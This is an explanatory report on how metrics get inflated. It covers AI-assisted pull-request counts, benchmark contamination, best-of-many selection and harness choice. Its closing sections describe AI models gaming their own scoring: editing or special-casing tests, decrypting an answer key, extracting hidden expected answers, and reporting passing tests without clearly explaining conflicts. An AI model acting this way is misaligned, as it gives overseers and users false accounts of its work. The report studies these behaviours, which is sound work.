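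He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the order, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Part of the increase was a general rise across the company. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attributed about a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. They were less sure of the size of this effect than of its direction, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

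Four checks gave little sign of gaming. Output hardly changed when the order came, but rose as each developer started using AI and gained experience with it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pull requests. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. The records end two months before the deadline, so they can't show whether developers rushed at the end or output dropped afterwards.

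He and colleagues then looked at quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise.

The merge rate is a poor second measure because merging was part of the target and the review process changed as output grew. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human scrutiny, the merge rate could have stayed stable even if the code got worse. Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, but they don't capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

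He and colleagues concluded that their checks were evidence against gaming but did not show what the extra code was worth. To measure its value, they would have needed data closer to the customer, such as how much people used the new features.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated how three generations of AI tools affected commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose much less, by 30% according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

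By the formula, about 83% of the increase in commits did not carry over to releases. Not all of this should be called inflation, because Demirer and colleagues were not studying a target. They attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to do the other work that turns code into a product. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

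Other public data have the same limitation as the company's metric. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that a GitHub search found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. This count does not measure how much additional usable software resulted.

The company may therefore have reached its target honestly and still have gained much less than twice the value. The GitHub study does not show whether this happened, because the company's staff and incentives differ from those of the average GitHub developer, and a business that continuously updates an online service may not publish separate releases. Neither study rules out a delay between writing more code and getting something useful from it.

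### Designs that make gaming harder

A second measure usually reveals inflation after it has happened. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses ways to discourage gaming in advance, all of which have drawbacks.

People cannot aim at a metric they don't know. Secrecy works best when they understand the goal well enough to pursue it anyway, because otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy also tends to wear off, because people can learn about the metric from who gets rewarded. A school test with new questions each year is only partly secret. Texas, for example, published its questions after every test and then set very similar ones. AI tests that use tasks developers have never seen also rely on secrecy.

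Under randomisation, people know the possible metrics but not which will count. Suppose the council in the first town has five layouts for its fractions questions and draws one by lot on the morning of the test. If drilling one layout adds 10 points when that layout is drawn, it now adds only 2 on average for the same work. Teaching fractions properly helps with all five. But luck then affects the rewards, which people may resent. If the lottery also decides which subjects count, a teacher can do excellent work in a subject that is not drawn and get no reward for it.

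An authority can also choose part of the metric after the work is done. It might announce ten measures, then discard those that people seem to have gamed, so anyone who games a measure risks wasting the effort. But a manager could pick the measures that favour a friend, and even an honest choice may look unfair. People also wait longer to learn how they did. Manheim suggests leaving the choice to someone without a direct stake, or committing in advance to a random draw, which removes the discretion.

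Using several measures makes gaming harder because a trick that raises one may lower another. If a school is judged only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of science or art may protect the time spent on those subjects. For the software company, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of code review alongside output. But with many measures, employees may not know what to focus on, and managers find it harder to predict how people will game the combination.

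If a second measure is added to the reward, people have a reason to inflate it too, so it can no longer serve as an independent check. Klein and colleagues propose keeping some tests separate and having outsiders give them to samples of pupils from time to time. The national assessment already works roughly this way, but its independence makes it less useful to schools. It does not test every subject each year or report results for individual schools, so a head teacher cannot use it to find out which classes need help.

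## How developers' choices raise AI benchmark scores

AI developers test their own models and publish the results, much as the software company that doubled its pull requests counted its own output. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark seldom has a pass mark, but a high score attracts customers and investors, so developers have a reason to raise their scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included results on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, in the documents they published with their models.

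The rankings' influence on users is less clear. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, seven of whom chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. Nearly all distrusted the published rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

A published score can overstate a model's ability for three reasons. The training data may have included the tasks or their answers, which is called contamination. The developer may have trained the model heavily on the kind of task in the benchmark, at the expense of other things people need. Or the developer may have tried many model versions, settings or harnesses and reported the best result. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory during a test and records the result.

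### Contamination

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, and a published benchmark can easily end up in them. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the tasks with their answers and gets all of those right, and that it can solve a share a of tasks it has never seen. Then

inflation = c × (1 − a)

Suppose a model can solve 60% of unseen tasks and has already seen 20% of a benchmark's tasks. If it solves every task it has seen, it scores 68%, which is inflated by 8 points. A stronger model that can solve 90% of unseen tasks gains only 2 points from the same exposure, so equal contamination makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

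Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs that a model has already seen the test questions, a problem called contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a study in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could still guess it. It also cites a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that works consistently in all settings. This makes it hard to rule out contamination or to say how many points of a given score come from it.

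Another approach is to write a new test that closely resembles the public one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Their set, GSM1k, has about a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, probably because they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

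### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for about 18 months. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or feature request that a programmer resolved in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The harness then runs tests that the model cannot see, some to check that the fix works and others to check that it has not broken anything else.

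OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking engineers to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and it audited the set again in February 2026. The reports, fixes and project release notes behind the tasks are public, so they are likely to be in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

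Exposure to a benchmark's tasks during training raises scores. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its questions over 15 turns, and OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task's report. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from the task's ID alone.

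Faulty tests lower scores. An audit covered 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the model could not have inferred, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

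The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which models often failed and which were therefore more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, and all the other tasks were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The two problems also interact, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name that a faulty test requires. It can then pass a test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning both the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. If exposure to the original fixes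 explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to the model's score. Once models have solved most of the sound tasks, further gains increasingly have to come from memory. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and stopped reporting the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research institute that runs many benchmarks, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and that software engineers found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

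Some faults in SWE-bench Pro inflate scores. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The AI agents that reviewed the tasks put this share at 4.1%.

If all the broken tasks, 30% of the benchmark, were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through lax tests, good guesses or knowledge of the original fix. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which fits the top score better. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'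 histories.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program that got high scores on eight benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The program scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, and it got all eight scores without solving a single task, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks how the model got it. The experiment is not evidence that any developer got its published score this way.

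### Training for the kind of task in the test

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still train for the test. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site scores each model on its wins and losses, much like a chess rating. New requests arrive constantly, so no model can memorise them all in advance, but a developer can learn what visitors tend to ask and which answers they like.

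In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on Arena data helps by raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% across versions of a model. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings.

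Developers do not have equal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 publicly downloadable models had together received less than a third.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, argue that developers would specialise like this even if nobody leaked a test question. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, a developer that knows which kinds of task a benchmark covers has a reason to work only on those. The scores will be accurate for those tasks but overstate the model's general ability. Truong and colleagues prove that if a benchmark publishes a fixed choice of tasks and leaves some out, there are always circumstances in which the developer's best strategy produces a worse model for users than it could have built.

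Their remedy combines two of the safeguards that Manheim discusses, secrecy and randomisation. The tester draws a task at random from a private collection, so the developer does best by training for everything it thinks the tester might hold. This can include tasks that the tester has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they could come up. The result depends on how well the developer's guesses match what users need. Averaged over the tasks that users care about, the model falls short of the best possible one by at most

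4 × B × d

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task, and d is the distance between what the developer expects to be tested on and what users need, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If B is 50 points and d is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 20 points. This is a loose upper limit, and the true shortfall may be much smaller.

A result from a single task is also very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-task result will typically be off by 20 points, and an average over 100 tasks by only 2. But the developer also learns far more about the collection from each round of 100 tasks, so after enough rounds it can specialise again. Truong and colleagues conclude that the tester has to keep adding new kinds of task, because fresh questions of the old kinds are not enough. Their mathematical analysis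 and a simulation based on an existing benchmark show that developers have a reason to specialise, but not how far they actually do.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model once each and publishes the highest score. If the test's noise follows a bell curve, that score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations of noise above the versions' true level. The table shows how this gap grows with the number of versions, and how many points it equals when the standard deviation of the noise is 10 points.

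| Versions tested | Lead in standard deviations of noise | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

This lead is entirely inflation, because all the versions are equally good. The first few versions add the most to it, so a limit of three would remove most of the inflation, while a limit of 50 would remove little of it.

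Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena, under invented names, and have the site publish a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

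Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to LMArena to show how much chance can affect a score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer can benefit from this noise by publishing only the higher score.

The two sides differ widely on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations do little to settle it, because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena called the simulation's assumptions arbitrary and put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. By the table's arithmetic, LMArena's figure implies noise of about 5 points. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20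 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, they imply noise of about 10 points and a gain of about 20 from 27 versions. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version has collected when the developer chooses among them.

LMArena also argued that the luck soon disappears, because a released model keeps collecting new votes. The bonus does fade in the long run, but a model with 3,000 lucky votes still has about half of it after collecting another 3,000 that count equally. The bonus is also largest at launch, when the score gets the most attention.

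When the versions differ in quality, part of the top scorer's lead is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of ten versions will then lead the average by about 28 points, of which 19 are real and 9 are luck. This supports LMArena's claim that private testing helps developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first response had missed the main problem. If developers can submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but one, they have a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the public learns less about how good their models usually are.

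A developer can also enter one version of a model in a ranking and release another to the public, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. The model rose to second place on Chatbot Arena in early April 2025, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a reposted news report, explains that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one people could use. Meta admitted this, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The public therefore did not benefit from the Arena version's lead over the public version, whether that lead was real or due to luck.

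LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. By September 2025, its policy limited the leaderboard to generally available models. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing the score of every version, including private ones, and capping the number of private versions a developer can test at once, for example at three.

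### One model under different test conditions

The choice of harness can matter far more than luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, publishes some of the games and keeps others back for its official results. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the unpublished games with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

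| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long histories to fit the model's memory. Astra scored much higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

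OpenAI had argued for such features in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the unpublished games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

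Nobody cheated in either case, and whether the higher score is inflated depends on what people use it for. A customer whose software uses the same features gets something close to the 99.9% system. Comparing models from different companies requires the same conditions for all of them, which is why ARC Prize defended its standard setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both results. Other models can also gain from a better harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

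Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the models were tested on different harnesses. Many news reports, including The Next Web's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92.1 points. On the standard harness, the gain was 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points, about 40% of the apparent gain, came from giving Astra a harness that Sol didn't have.

OpenAI also chose the effort setting that gave the highest score. Its launch post stated that scores were "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). With the adapter, this choice added little, because the best of the six results was only 1.6 points above their average. A draft post that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the maximum-effort score of 98.6%, but the published post gave the higher score from the run at high effort.

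Other numbers in the post changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% on the same test. A competing Anthropic model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Most of the changes favoured Astra, but two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark went up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That is too little to explain the largest changes. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considered such late changes routine, because developers are still adjusting the model, the harness and the grading in the hours before a launch.

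Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that developers can rerun tests under different conditions "in a very tight timeframe", so rerunning is one of the methods that suit a deadline. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test, so outsiders cannot work out how noisy the result is.

### How much of the progress is real

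Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that machines can never match human intelligence in general, use the faults in these benchmarks to argue that rising scores are not evidence of growing ability. They note that leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out. They concede that the newer tasks were harder, so contamination cannot explain the whole gap. Scores on SWE-bench Pro later rose to 80.3%, which weakens their case further unless that rise was mostly inflation.

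There is some evidence that looking up answers does not explain all of the rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro. The company Cursor retested Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark after cutting off its access to project histories and restricting its use of the web, where it could look up fixes. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). Lookups had therefore added up to 14 points, but the lower score is still more than three times the best result at the benchmark's launch. The restrictions do not remove what a model memorised in training, however, and better harnesses probably also contributed to the gain.

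The unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3 provide better evidence, because developers could not have trained on them before the test came out. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, each without the provider's special features. A rise of over 60 points is far too large to come from noise or from picking the best of six effort settings. The games are not perfectly secret, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers sends the games to those servers.

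Training for the style of the games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize publishes 25 of them, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones with the official harness. It may have learned something specific to the published games, or those games may just be easier. In a public competition on ARC-AGI-3, one prize-winning entrant told ARC Prize that results on the published games did not reliably predict the official ranking. A model that learns to solve unfamiliar games of a given type has acquired a real skill, but that skill may not extend to very different work.

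In Artificial Analysis's own tests, Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. But Astra did worse than the previous model on some other tests, including one that weights tasks by their economic value. This pattern would be surprising if one general ability explained all of Astra's scores.

Records of real use can show whether a gain on a fixed test matters in practice. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed test of AI code-review tools, based on 50 pull requests, with a daily record of whether programmers acted on the tools' suggestions. The two measures ranked 11 tools similarly on precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful, with a correlation of 0.69. They did not agree on a combined score that also counts the problems a tool missed, partly because programmers leave some real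 problems unfixed. Zhang and colleagues were also able to run the fixed test before and after five sudden shifts in the tools' daily results. Scores on the fixed test moved in the same direction as the daily results all five times.

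## When AI models game the scoring themselves

A developer can knowingly inflate a score by publishing only the best of ten results, but a model can also earn a high score in a way that its developer never intended and may have forbidden. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, and they use both terms to describe the model's behavior, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

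Training can teach a model to game its scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training process makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. The scorer may be a set of software tests or a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people prefer. Suppose a model solves a programming task properly in 30 of 100 attempts, and in two others it writes code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. All 32 attempts get full marks, so training strengthens both methods. On harder tasks the proper method often fails while the trick still works, so training shifts the model towards the trick. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), says that a scorer that checks only the final result does not constrain any of the steps before it.

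### The over-optimisation law

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a reward model's score can drift from the quality it is meant to measure. Human judges would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's comparisons of about 90,000 pairs of answers. They then selected answers that the proxies scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them. As this optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

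The simplest method they tried was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in true score over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the chosen answers differ from what the starting model usually writes. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both come from fitting the formula to data, and they depend on the proxy's size and training.

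R expands to αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), where the slope is zero and d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is therefore hardly better than choosing from six, although the proxy rates its favourite much higher.

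Gao and colleagues devised the formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. Penalizing divergence, which developers often do to keep a model close to its starting point, had the same effect as stopping training early.

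The fall in the true score also shows that ordinary noise was not the only cause. In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, with normally distributed noise, the true score grows more slowly than the proxy but never declines.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that use no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a much larger judge, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In its formula, performance grows roughly with the square root of the divergence until the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Beyond that, only more data helps, and only slowly. Going from 1,000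 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by about 41%. These proxies are small by current standards, so the exact curve for the largest commercial models remains uncertain.

### When rare errors are enormous

A penalty for diverging from the starting model can fail completely if the scorer's errors are occasionally huge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the reward as true quality plus an error. They proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not extremely rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward without moving far from its starting point or improving in true quality.

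Suppose one answer in a million is worthless but gets a score of 10,000 by mistake. A model that learns to give that answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 100 points, even if its other answers stay the same. The penalty for this change is small because the divergence is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers.

If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, optimisation improves the true result. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a divergence of over 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the errors of real scorers probably depend on the quality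 of the answer.

A reward with an upper limit rules out enormous errors. Software tests that only pass or fail have such a limit, but a false solution can still get the same full marks as a real one.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether a model passed coding tests honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In "one-off" tasks, a test expects a wrong value, and in "conflicting" tasks, two tests require different results from the same code. The instructions told models to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and never to edit the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions.

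GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test or returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference, especially for GPT-5.

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
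|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero for all models, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

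*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of ImpossibleBench's 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because the changed test files were broken. A test file that won't run blocks some ways of cheating, but it also gives a model a legitimate reason to edit the file, so the effect on the published cheating rates is unclear.

The cheating rate is also different from score inflation. On an ordinary benchmark, cheating, like contamination, adds points only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail:

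inflation = (1 − a) × h

Suppose a model can solve a share a of the tasks honestly and cheats successfully on a share h of the rest. If a is 70% and h is 50%, the model scores 85%, 15 points above its honest score. But GPT-5's 54% on ImpossibleBench can't simply be used as h for SWE-bench Verified, because ImpossibleBench leaves its tests open to the model and SWE-bench Verified hides them.

### Newer models

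*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven newer models on 20 small programming tasks of the same kind in September and October 2026, with 120 attempts per model. GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 judged whether the reports from cheating attempts clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol helped judge its own reports, but an explanation counted as clear only if both judges found it clear.

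| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts clearly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | None to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | None to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Part of the cheating came from unclear instructions, which told models to follow the specification but also said that the team would accept the task when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that gave the specification priority and told models to report the conflict, the models didn't cheat in any of 280 further attempts. But confusion doesn't explain why most reports of cheating attempts failed to describe the conflict clearly, since the model's written reasoning had recognised it in 97% of those attempts. A user who reads, correctly, that all tests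 pass would wrongly conclude that the work follows the specification.

Asking a model about its behaviour is a poor additional check for cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol chose no shortcuts in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of the real tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

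A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling models to produce valid results lowered cheating by only about 6 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 may be more honest than Opus 4.6, but small tasks with an obvious contradiction may also be easier to handle honestly. *CheatBench* (2026) found frequent cheating by current models on a wider range of work, including mathematical research and visual tasks.

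Researchers disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did. AISI found that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, but it saw no clear trend with ability. It thinks the details of training matter more.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also disrupts tests meant to measure ability. While taking BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted its answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

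In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) found a more serious case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

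| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. To see how this can happen, suppose ten tasks take people more than 20 hours each, and the model solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers drop those five tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule puts the model above 50% on these tasks, and so puts its horizon above 20 hours.

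METR considers none of the three values robust, because the result depends heavily on how testers detect and treat cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so its interval is very wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a harness with different instructions might have produced different values.

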